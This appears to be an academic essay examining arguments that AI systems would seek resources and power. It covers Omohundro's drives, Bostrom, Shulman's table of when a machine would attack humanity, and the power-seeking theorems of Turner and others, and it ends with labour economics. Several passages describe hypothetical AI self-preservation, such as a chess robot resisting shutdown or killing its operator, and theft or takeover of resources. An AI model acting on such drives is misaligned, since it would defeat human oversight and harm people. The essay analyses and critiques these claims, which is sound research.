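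In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) admits that this doesn't tell us much about machines, because a program that developed in some complicated way may not obey the axioms. He therefore argues that a system that violates them will sometimes use up resources for nothing, a weakness he calls a "vulnerability".

His first example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto. Suppose the driver starts in Palo Alto with 30 litres of petrol, each trip uses 3 litres, and he always thinks the move is worth the petrol. After nine trips he is back in Palo Alto with 3 litres.

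Beliefs can cause similar losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay 55p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 55p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells him both collects £1.10 and pays out £1, whatever the weather. Omohundro calls such bets "Dutch bets". His theorem is that a system without either sort of vulnerability must behave as a rational economic agent.

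Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembers a bird that attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, the birds that ignored them would have had more offspring, but evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that occur. A program that can examine and rewrite itself could look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro concludes that it would keep removing them until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory.

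### Does the argument assume that the agent minds the loss?

In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro defines a vulnerability as something that causes an agent to lose resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". This definition uses the agent's values to judge the benefit but not the loss, and an agent has no reason to mind losing resources unless it had some use for them.

The driver accepted every trip. To show that he made a mistake, we have to compare being in Palo Alto with 30 litres of petrol to being there with 3 litres. He is worse off only if he prefers having more petrol in the same place. That preference is separate from his three about cities, and it is a form of the non-satiation assumption. If he had no other use for the petrol, he lost nothing by using it, and he gained some pleasure if he enjoys driving.

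So the first step does assume that the agent minds losing resources. Omohundro supplies this assumption in the Summit talk, just before he defines a vulnerability. He says that anything an agent wants to do requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and that for almost any goal, an agent with more of these can achieve the goal better.

This doesn't make the argument circular, because "resources are useful" is a weaker claim than "agents will seek resources". But we can no longer assume, as a separate premise, that the agent is rational regardless of what it wants. The creature that only wanted to lie on its beach could keep circular preferences about petrol stations for ever, because wasting resources would give it no reason to change them.

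An agent that does mind the loss can prevent it in several ways. The driver could give up any one of his three preferences about cities, and his favourite city would then depend on which preference he gave up. He could also keep all three and make it a rule to stay in Berkeley once he gets there. That would save petrol, although no utility function would describe his preferences. The waste argument works best against an agent that acts on each preference whenever it can.

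Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet at all, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of making them consistent. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro accepts that a system will remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. If a fault would waste 27 litres of petrol but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever mattering, it is worth using at most 0.027 litres to remove it.

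In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines the argument that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if maximising expected utility. He calls the argument "surprisingly simple" and names Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 papers among its inspirations. If the argument fails for some systems, they may still seek resources, but we would need another reason to expect them to.

### The resource balance principle

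Omohundro expects a self-improving system to start by rearranging what it already has. His rule for this is the "resource balance principle", which he derives in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) from an ordinary programming problem. More memory can often make a program faster, for instance by letting it store answers it would otherwise have to recompute. The gain usually shrinks as the program gets more memory.

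Suppose two programs share *S* units of memory and we want to minimise their total running time. If the first program gets *s* units, the total is *T*₁(*s*) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*). At the best division, moving a little memory from one program to the other makes no difference, so

*T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*).

Say that the first program takes 100/*s* seconds with *s* units of memory, the second takes 400/*s*, and they have 30 units between them. The best division is 10 units for the first and 20 for the second, for a total of 30 seconds. A little more memory would then speed up either program at the same rate, one second per unit. An equal division would take about 33 seconds. Another unit would then save the second program about 1.7 seconds and the first only about 0.4, so moving memory from the first to the second would shorten the total time.

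This rule for allocating memory is the equal-margins rule for consumers, with memory in place of money and time saved in place of utility. Omohundro also applies it to processors, network connections, hardware cooling and what a system remembers. By this rule, a system should keep a full record of an encounter with a tiger, since the record may save it later, and compress or forget experiences unlikely to matter again.

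The rule also applies to thinking. A system must decide how long to think before it acts, as a chess player with a clock does on every move. It could also think about how long to think, and so on without end. Omohundro replies that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking.

Omohundro also extends the rule to hearts and lungs. If a bigger heart would help a body more than bigger lungs, the body would do better with a larger heart and smaller lungs. The rule describes an actual body only if natural selection has found the best division between them, and his story about the bird is a reason to doubt that it always does.

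The resource balance principle applies to resources a system already has, and Omohundro treats the drive to acquire more separately. Even a completely satisfied system can obey the principle, because if no part of the system would benefit from more memory, the marginal gains are all zero and therefore equal.

### From chess to spaceships

In the Summit talk, Omohundro adapts an old joke that programmers are devices for turning pizza into code, and describes rational systems as devices for turning resources into expected utility. From this he derives four drives: to use resources efficiently, to preserve themselves, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of achieving their goals. He says a system need not follow these drives, but will be economically worse off if it doesn't.

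Omohundro states a condition here that he leaves out of his other talks. An agent will have these drives "if its goals are improved by having more resources". With that condition, the conclusion nearly follows from the definition of a rational agent, once we account for what the agent gives up to get the resources. It is still unclear how many goals meet the condition. Omohundro says almost all do, but he supports this with examples rather than a count.

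Omohundro's main example is a chess robot, and buying a faster processor is the least harmful thing it would do. If somebody unplugs the robot, it misses every win it would have had afterwards. With a hundred games left and a 60% winning rate, it would miss 60 expected wins. A robot that expects people to unplug it for good loses no wins by resisting, so it would resist even if it had only a small chance of success. He wrote in 2013 that if the roboticist kept trying to unplug it, the robot would look for a way to stop him permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The robot would also resist learning draughts, since it would then play less chess.

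The robot would break into other machines to use their computing power. It would want resources early so that it could use them for longer and get them before others did. Most resources are in space, so it would want to go there. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," Omohundro told the Summit audience.

Omohundro considered giving machines goals with built-in limits on resource use, but thought they would always be under pressure to acquire more. That claim is too strong. If a robot's goal is to win a hundred games and it is certain that it has won them, its utility function gives it no reason to acquire anything. Any remaining pressure would have to come from doubt about whether it had won, as with Bostrom's agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips.

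*AI prediction case study 5*, a post that examines Omohundro's paper as a forecast, divides his thesis into a weaker claim, that an AI system of a generic design could end up with these drives, and a stronger claim, that it very likely would. The post finds strong evidence in the paper for the weaker claim. That seems fair, since one well-described chess robot is enough to show that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour, but not how often this would happen.

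### Why people accumulate, and why Bostrom thinks machines would

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering and said his own paper had the same underlying idea. But his case for resource acquisition doesn't depend on the waste argument. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He can therefore take it for granted that a very intelligent agent will usually notice what would help it, and he has to show only that more resources would help.

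Bostrom begins with people, who usually acquire far more than they need to live. They do this partly for comfort and convenience, but he thinks a great deal of it is social, because people use wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence, partly by displaying it. Less often, people want money for altruistic projects or for expensive aims that don't involve others.

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a machine with no rivals or neighbours would want only enough computing power to run its own mind, perhaps with a pleasant virtual world. The explanation above could suggest this because wealth brings status only if other people have less of it, and such a machine could not gain status by getting richer.

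Bostrom's first reason is that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and advanced technology would let it do much more. A machine could use more computing power to think faster or for longer, and more matter to build backups and defences. It could also use both to create new lives, real or simulated. Bostrom thinks that such projects could easily use up more than one planet. His second reason is that advanced technology would make resources very easy to acquire.

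He applies both reasons to a machine that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still send probes to other stars and use the materials there to build computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Each improvement might be tiny, but getting the materials would take very little effort.

Bostrom claims that a very wide range of goals would lead a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals, to acquire resources without limit. He adds that an agent may do better to invest nothing in expansion if space travel takes many resources, and that an agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. A machine might also suspect that it is living in a simulation run by another machine, and what it had reason to do would then depend on its guess about the simulation's purpose. In his conclusion,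 Bostrom no longer mentions singletons and writes only that an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited resources "in many situations". Readers who start there may miss how much he assumed about the agent's position.

A machine could become more intelligent by acquiring computing power, but Bostrom also doubts that more intelligence is always worth having. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need to be clever itself. Similarly, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it now has less need for.

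### What replaces the market

Omohundro still includes money in one of his lists of resources. Bostrom's singleton has nobody to buy from, so, like Crusoe on his island, it can use matter only for things it knows how to make.

The claim that matter serves almost any goal therefore depends on a forecast about technology. Speaking at Stanford, Omohundro relied on the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for machines that build things atom by atom. One of these machines would weigh about a kilogram and produce about a kilogram of goods an hour, at a cost of about a dollar. The goods could include laptops, diamond rings or another machine like itself. Drexler, who was in the audience, interrupted to say that Omohundro was overstating the machine's abilities, and that it could make a very broad class of things but had many limits. An agent with Drexler's machine would find matter very useful, though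 not quite as useful as money is in a large market.

Omohundro thought that energy would be the main limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information produces at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer can avoid most of this heat by running each calculation forwards, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards. Such a machine would need much less energy for the same work. Whether it would then seek less energy in total depends on how many more calculations it has a use for, as Omohundro's remark about spaceships suggests.

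### One goal in place of many

Robbins described agents with several ends, but the chess robot has only one, so on his account its choice between a processor and a book of openings would be a technical problem. The robot still has opportunity costs.

Omohundro considered machines with several goals. In the 2008 lecture he supposed that the makers of the chess robot also want it to play draughts, so it must weigh one game against the other. He used a utility function to settle such conflicts. The machine then maximises a single number, but its designers have to decide how much each goal adds to that number. An economist who is neutral between ends, as in Robbins's book, could not tell them how much to choose.

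A person's other ends often limit how much he acquires. Robbins's man living alone stops working because he also wants leisure. The chess robot has no use for leisure, and it will keep acquiring computing power until the effort prevents more wins than the power adds. Its behaviour is therefore much more extreme than that of people who enjoy chess.

But giving a machine more goals doesn't always make it seek fewer resources. If the chess robot also has the goal of winning at draughts, it has a second use for computing power and may try to get more of it. A second goal restrains the robot only if acquiring resources would interfere with that goal, as robbing a bank interferes with Thorstad's concern for fairness. The chess robot is dangerous because of what its utility function leaves out, and a utility function with fifty goals could leave out the same things.

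Omohundro also compares his machines to American companies that have a duty to maximise profit. He describes acquisition as such a company's only goal, so the comparison can't show that agents with other goals also end up acquiring things. It does illustrate how an agent might behave if its only goal took no account of the harm it did.

### Corn, theft and murder

When Robbins discusses economics and institutions, he assumes a legal framework in which a man called Primus may buy corn but may not kill for it. Omohundro makes no such assumption about machines, and in his 2013 text he writes that systems will be motivated to take other agents' resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

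The assumption greatly affects what an agent will do. Suppose the corn is worth 10 to Primus, and its owner will trade it for fish that Primus values at 6. Trading leaves Primus better off by 4. Taking the corn by force leaves him better off by 10, minus the risk and injury of the fight. If he counts the risk and injury as a loss of 7, he gains only 3 and does better to trade. If he finds a sword that reduces this loss to 2, he gains 8 by force, although he wants the corn as much as before.

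Robbins's definition doesn't exclude force, since he thought the organisers of a war could hardly manage without economics. Economists add the law as an assumption when they analyse exchange. This lets them say that both parties expect to gain, because either could have refused. Without that assumption, the claim that agents will seek resources is much more alarming, even if the rest of the argument stays the same.

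At Stanford, Omohundro explained the danger with another term from economics, "externalities", which are the effects of an agent's actions on others. A machine that only maximises its own performance ignores them. He wanted to give machines cooperative goals and to restore something like Robbins's framework, with laws for machines and ways of enforcing them. He pointed out that human laws usually prevent sociopaths, whom he put at 4% of the population, from doing harm.

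A law can restrain the chess robot only by making crime reduce the number of games it expects to win. Suppose the robot expects 60 wins as things are. With the money from a bank robbery it could expect 80, but if the police catch it, they will switch it off and it will win no more games. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the robbery gives it 80 × (1 − *p*) expected wins, which is more than 60 if *p* is below one quarter. The law therefore restrains the robot only while the police catch enough robbers. A machine that can defeat or deceive the police is in the same position as Primus with his sword.

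Machines might also protect property without police. Omohundro suggests that a weak system could scramble its stored energy so that no other system could use it, and destroy the key if a stronger system attacked. The stronger system would then get nothing by force and would do better to trade. Similarly, the owner of the corn could threaten to burn it. But burning the corn doesn't help its owner once Primus has attacked, so Primus may not believe the threat. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with one solution, in which an agent changes its own utility function to make itself value retaliation, even when retaliating does it harm, and then lets others see the change.

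### Shulman's reply

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, later argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in some cases than they seem. He considered machines that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such a machine is less likely to win a conflict and also has less reason to start one. On his account, its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with what it would get from successful aggression and from failure.

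This is the choice Tarsney described between keeping a position and risking it for a more powerful one. Here, the agent would keep its position by cooperating.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. A machine that attacks gets all of them if it wins and none if it fails, and having none has a utility of zero. If it cooperates, people let it have either 1 unit or 10. It would attack if its chance of winning were higher than the utility of cooperating divided by the utility of winning. The table gives this threshold for three machines.

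| Utility of *R* units | Offered 1 unit | Offered 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 1% | 10% |
| √*R* | 10% | about 32% |
| Rises to 1 unit, then stays level | never | never |

All three machines have a use for resources, but they differ greatly in their willingness to fight for them. Shulman suggests that if people can't make machines robustly safe, they could reduce the risk by building machines whose demands can be satisfied with few resources, like the third one. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning, as offering 10 units instead of 1 does for the first two machines.

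The reply is weaker for very powerful machines. With a 90% chance of winning, the first two machines would attack even if people offered them 10 units. The reply also depends on people keeping their promises and on the machine believing that they will. If the third machine thinks there is a 1% chance that people will take back its unit, cooperation gives it a 99% chance of getting what it wants, so it would attack if it were more than 99% sure of winning and keeping what it won. A limited goal makes conflict less attractive here, but it doesn't fully remove the doubts that made Bostrom's agent keep checking its paperclips.

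### What they took from economics

In the two talks of 2007, Omohundro credits his model of a rational agent to von Neumann and Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, and describes their theory as a foundation of modern microeconomics. He doesn't mention Robbins in these talks, the 2008 lecture or the 2013 text. When he explains why resources are scarce or useful, he appeals to physics.

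Bostrom doesn't cite Robbins either. His reference list includes Omohundro and Shulman, several philosophers, and a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, but no work of economics. *The Superintelligent Will* still draws on expected utility, which he could have learned from the textbook or from other philosophers. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes expected utility maximisation as a perspective that economics and AI share.

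Robbins and the writers on machines share a framework of ends, means and choice, but nothing in these texts shows that they took it from him. They could not have taken their treatment of risk from him, because he published his definition twelve years before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory, and he held that people's valuations only rank things. We can tell from a ranking that the chess robot prefers 80 wins to 60, and 60 to none. To work out whether it would rob a bank, we also had to know how large a risk it would take to get from 60 to 80.

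## Formal tests of the phrase "almost any goal"

Economists can assume that consumers want more, but machines could have any goal, so anyone who claims that machines will want more has to show that this holds for most goals. Omohundro gave examples, but showing this formally requires a model of what resources do and a way of counting goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources but does not count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does count them, but its model includes options without representing resources separately.

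### A world of regions

In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the world consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use up resources, leave them intact or yield new ones. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

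*U* = *u*₁(*s*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest total. Anything that makes more actions possible counts as a resource, including technology.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of that region gives it the same utility. People might live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns, at every step, all the resources it uses, and at some step yields new ones. They prove three theorems:

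1. If an optimal plan leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal plan extracts new resources there.
2. If those new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal plan extracts some.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

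Suppose a robot values its workshop's output at 60 without outside timber and 64 with timber from a nearby wood. If the robot is indifferent to the wood, every optimal plan takes some timber. If the difference between the best and worst state of the wood is worth 3 to the robot, it still takes some, because the gain of 4 exceeds any possible loss. If that difference is worth 5, the third theorem doesn't apply and the robot may leave the wood alone.

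The proofs are short, and the paper describes its theorems as not mathematically difficult. The agent can carry on with its plan elsewhere and add the cheap lunch, so it loses nothing. This is the budget-set argument from consumer theory. To show a strict gain, consumer theory assumes local non-satiation, and the second theorem assumes the agent has something better to do with the extra resources.

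The definition of a cheap lunch also removes most of what an agent must give up to acquire resources, because the agent uses only resources that would otherwise be idle and gets them all back. Since only the final state counts, the agent loses nothing by waiting either. The definition is too strict to cover the paper's own example of solar panels, because an agent that uses energy to make a panel gets that energy back later, not in the same step.

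The theorems also don't establish how much the agent will take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this with a toy world in which each region is a row of *m* bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, then every optimal plan burns all the bits in the ignored region, or all but one.

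The agent strips the ignored region only if the other regions contain enough zeros to change. Suppose the ignored region has ten bits, and the other regions contain two zeros and otherwise only ones. The agent burns two bits to change the two zeros, and then has no use for the other eight. This leaves open the original question of how many goals give an agent that much to improve.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply their model to the Earth to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave us alone because space has abundant resources. They argue that a machine could take those resources and ours as well, and would leave ours only if taking them used up more than it gained. They doubt that taking them would use up so much, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times as much energy in living matter. Their reply about abundance seems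 right, but the figures measure only what the machine would gain. What it would use up depends on its technology and on whether anyone could stop it.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results plausible but not especially new. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also points out that somebody has to choose the weights in the toy world. If the designers gave the human region a large weight, the agent would bring resources into it. The best reply, already in the original paper, is that such an agent would fill the region with 1s whether or not humans wanted 1s. But the theorems do not address how closely a machine's values would match human values.

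### Two roads

Turner and colleagues count how many goals favour each choice. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two roads and can't turn back. The first leads to A, and the second leads to a fork where the agent can go on to B or C. Suppose also that we know nothing about the agent's goal and treat all six rankings of A, B and C as equally likely. A comes first in two of them, so two thirds of the goals favour the second road. This is because the second road has two chances to include the agent's favourite, not because anything about B or C makes them better than A.

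The general method takes any goal and rearranges which places get which values. Suppose a goal gives 10 to A, 5 to B and 0 to C, so it favours the first road. Swapping the values of A and B gives a goal that favours the second. Every goal that favours the first road has such a partner, and no two share one, so at least as many goals favour the second road. The swap works because the second road's options "contain a copy" of the first road's, meaning that if we relabel A as B, every option on the first road is also on the second.

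This argument alone guarantees only that at least as many goals favor the second road as the first. The share is two thirds here because there are two such swaps, A with B and A with C. Turner and colleagues leave open whether having more swaps always strengthens the tendency.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and actions that take the agent from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent adds up its rewards over time, and a discount rate γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

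POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over a range of goals. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer control it. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If the values of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent stays wherever it ends up, its power is 1/2 at A, the average of one random draw, and 2/3 at the fork, the average of the better of two draws.

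In consumer theory, a larger budget keeps every old option, so it is no worse for any goal. Here the second road is worse for a third of the goals, because it doesn't lead to A. Turner and colleagues require only that the larger set of options contain a copy of the smaller one, so their conclusion holds only for most goals. A road that led to A, B and C would be like the larger budget, because it would be better for two thirds of the goals and make no difference to the rest.

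### Charging a toll

So far the second road has been free. If it costs something, we need to know how much better one place is than another, and rankings don't tell us that. Let the three values again be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the second road cost *c*. A goal favours it if the better of B and C, minus *c*, is worth more than A. The share of goals that do is

2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3.

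A fairly small toll of 0.2 lowers the share from two-thirds to about 47%. The share is one half at a toll of about 0.17.

The share is also 47% if the toll road leads to A, B and C, because agents that rank A first can get there for free. With nine destinations on the toll road and only A on the free one, paying is better for about 70% of goals. The share stays below 80% however many destinations we add, because an agent that values A at more than 0.8 can't gain enough from any other place to cover the toll.

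An agent that acquires a resource can do things it couldn't do before, but unlike an agent that is handed a larger budget, it usually has to give up time or effort first. We can't assume that this drawback is small for every goal. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that the drawbacks will be small for a very intelligent machine is assuming something about its desires.

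A one-off toll matters less to a patient agent. Suppose the agent collects the value of its destination in every period, and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The destination is then worth ten times its value per period, so a single toll of 0.2 has the same effect as a toll of 0.02 per period, and the share rises to about 65%. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future ignores the toll altogether.

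The most widely applicable theorem in Turner and colleagues is about agents of this last kind. It shows that most reward functions lead such an agent towards the larger of two sets of states where it could remain. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, the game stays in a single "game over" state if a ghost catches the player, whereas a player who survives can reach thousands of others. So most reward functions favour survival, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring. Another of their results covers agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries in the environment that they call "hard-to-satisfy".

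### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them. The conjecture is natural, since a full tank of fuel lets its owner reach more places than an empty one. But two examples in their appendices make it harder to infer claims about resources from claims about options.

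Suppose one road leads quickly to B or C, while a slower road leads to a junction for A, B and C. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the junction has a power of 3/4 and the quick road leads to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet the slower road is best for only a third of goals, because the other two thirds rank B or C first and do better on the quick road. Similarly, an agent that can already get what it wants may only lose time by collecting resources first.

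In the other example, which is about ability, an agent can reach three outcomes from one state, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. From another state it can easily reach either of two outcomes. A perfect agent has more power in the first state. A machine that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can do more from the second. Similarly, a resource gives an agent no extra options if it can't work out how to use the resource.

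Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking results from optimal agents to nearly optimal ones. In the two-road case, the fork has 1/6 more power than A. An agent still has more power at the fork than at A if its mistakes at the fork reduce its power there by less than 1/6 on average.

### Desires drawn at random

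Gallow instead gives every possible course of the world a number for how much the agent desires it, and draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a single choice between two acts, such as acquiring a resource or leaving it, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either one.

The bias he finds towards acts that leave less to chance appears only when there are more than two acts, and it can be small. In one illustration with three acts, their chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that no act becomes very unlikely when there are few alternatives. Each of three acts has at least a 25% chance, and each of four at least 12.5%.

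Gallow does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. If there are ten prizes and the agent values them independently, it will wait on the first day nine times out of ten. The reasoning is the same as in the two-road case, but with more destinations.

But he argues that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards resources, or even towards staying alive. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to many more possible futures, so an agent with random desires would usually prefer to play, despite the one-in-six chance of death. He also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible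 would take longer if it stopped to collect resources.

This result depends heavily on drawing the desires independently. In Gallow's method, how much an agent wants a world where it mines iron and makes ten paperclips is independent of how much it wants a world where it makes ten paperclips without mining. Bostrom's paperclip maker would value the two worlds equally. For a goal like that, free iron can't make things worse, and it helps if the agent is short of metal. Gallow thinks it is more realistic that an agent might mind the mining itself. We can't rule that out, but a machine that cares about every detail of history, each independently of the others, seems at least as odd as one that cares only about paperclips. He also considers it a fair concern that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, in which case its desires are not random.

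Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, that agents will preserve their own desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Counting sheep

An example from Thorstad shows how much depends on what we count. Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If we replaced A in the two-road case with ten rooms, each for counting a different flock, the first road would lead to the agent's favourite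 in ten cases out of twelve.

A sensible agent would more plausibly treat all the rooms alike than prefer Dreamland, so we have to know something about its values before we can count its options. If it did prefer Dreamland, offering one would be an easy way to keep machines out of trouble. Goals that distinguish between owning a power station and owning a candle seem more likely than goals that distinguish between flocks of imaginary sheep, which supports the claim that agents will seek resources. But this is a judgement about which goals are likely, and it can't come from permuting rewards.

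Thorstad also objects that the count leaves out any moral understanding or motivation the agent may have. For example, an agent may be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we rearrange the true moral values of these acts in every possible way, helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the arrangements. We wouldn't conclude from this that an agent with even moderate morals will probably harm her.

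Thorstad separately objects that the count leaves out the people who build a machine, who may be able to steer its rewards away from the catastrophic rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are likelier than others and that designers try to choose good rewards, but they warn that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. That worry is reasonable, but it is about how people build machines. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that training with different rewards would give machines different internal goals, so that the count would apply to trained systems too. Thorstad replies that this needs its own argument.

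None of these counts measures how strongly an agent would pursue such things. Thorstad defines Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as the claim that many agents would seek them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He finds no support for this claim in either model. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines with nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

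### Which options give more power?

Tarsney's criticism begins earlier, with what it means for one option to give an agent more power than another. The fork gives more power to an agent that likes B best, but not to one that likes A best. Turner and colleagues deal with this by averaging over goals. Tarsney accepts that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about what it wants. The idea may therefore predict less than it seems to. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says Bostrom's argument has a similar gap because it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

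Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If we ignore what it takes to get there, a position from which an agent can reach every outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants. Similarly, an agent that gains both iron and copper can still do everything it could do before, and an agent with nearly all the iron and copper has more of both than any rival.

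Smaller gains are harder to rank. An agent that gives up a tonne of copper for a tonne of iron may gain or lose power, depending on what it wants to make. In a market, money avoids this problem by providing a common measure of value, but an agent with nobody to trade with has no such measure.

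## When people stop acquiring: work, windfalls and limited wants

Turner and Gallow had to average over hypothetical goals because nobody knows which ones a future machine will have. We can observe people, though, and they often stop acquiring things well before they have to.

People may stop acquiring for different reasons. A nurse who turns down a Saturday shift may already have all the money she can use, in which case step 3 fails for her. She may want more money but want her Saturday more. That fits the economic picture, in which people stop when the next unit is worth less to them than what they would give up for it. Or she may have misjudged, and by her own standards would have been better off working. If people regularly misjudge, that undermines step 6, which relies on agents doing what best serves their ends.

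### A higher wage can mean less work

Two years before the *Essay*, Robbins published *On the Elasticity of Demand for Income in Terms of Effort* (1930). The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou had assumed that people work more when the government taxes their wages more heavily. Ambrosi (2013), in *Pigou and Keynes as custodians of the Cambridge School of Economics*, notes that Pigou gave no proof of this. Robbins showed that a heavier tax could either increase or reduce how much people work.

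He treated income as something that workers buy with effort. Suppose a man works 40 hours a week at £10 an hour and earns £400. Each pound takes him six minutes of work. If his wage rises to £12.50, a pound takes him less than five minutes. If he now wants £550 a week, he has to work 44 hours. If he wants £450, he needs to work only 36. Economists would call his demand for income elastic in the first case, because his income rises by a larger percentage than his wage, and inelastic in the second.

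A man who gets a raise and cuts his week to 36 hours still wants more money than he had. He has taken part of the raise as income and part as free time.

Economists now describe this with two effects, and Falgueras‐Sorauren (2010), in *New Lights on the Robbinsian Theory of Work Supply*, credits Robbins's paper with first applying them to work. When wages rise, people give up more pay for each hour they take off, which encourages them to work more (the substitution effect). They are also richer, so they can afford more time off (the income effect). The income effect tends to be larger for people who already work long hours, because the raise applies to every hour they work. If it outweighs the substitution effect at high wages, people work less as wages rise further, and a graph of hours against wages bends backwards.

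A worker's hours can fall even if he never has enough money. Let *Y* be his weekly income and *h* his hours, and let his utility be

−1/*Y* − *h*/16,000.

Every extra pound raises this number, so he never stops wanting more money. But when his wage rises from £10 to £40 an hour, his best choice changes from working 40 hours for £400 to working 20 hours for £800. He would still accept any money that came without work.

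Pigou replied that Robbins had misunderstood him, according to Ambrosi, who takes the story from Howson. He accepted the analysis but saw no need for the diagrams, which later made the paper famous. *A question of incentive?* (2007) finds Robbins's main results in a 1921 article by Dennis Robertson, who also considered that employers often fix the hours, a point Robbins left out. A man on a 40-hour contract who would rather work 36 may have to stay at 40, and his hours are then weak evidence of what he wants.

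### Taxi drivers and the daily target

New York taxi drivers can choose their hours more freely. A driver typically leases a cab for twelve hours, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, keeps the fares, and goes home when he likes. His hourly earnings vary from day to day. One good day makes almost no difference to his lifetime income, so the income effect should be close to zero. If he wants both money and leisure, he should work longer on good days and take his time off on bad ones.

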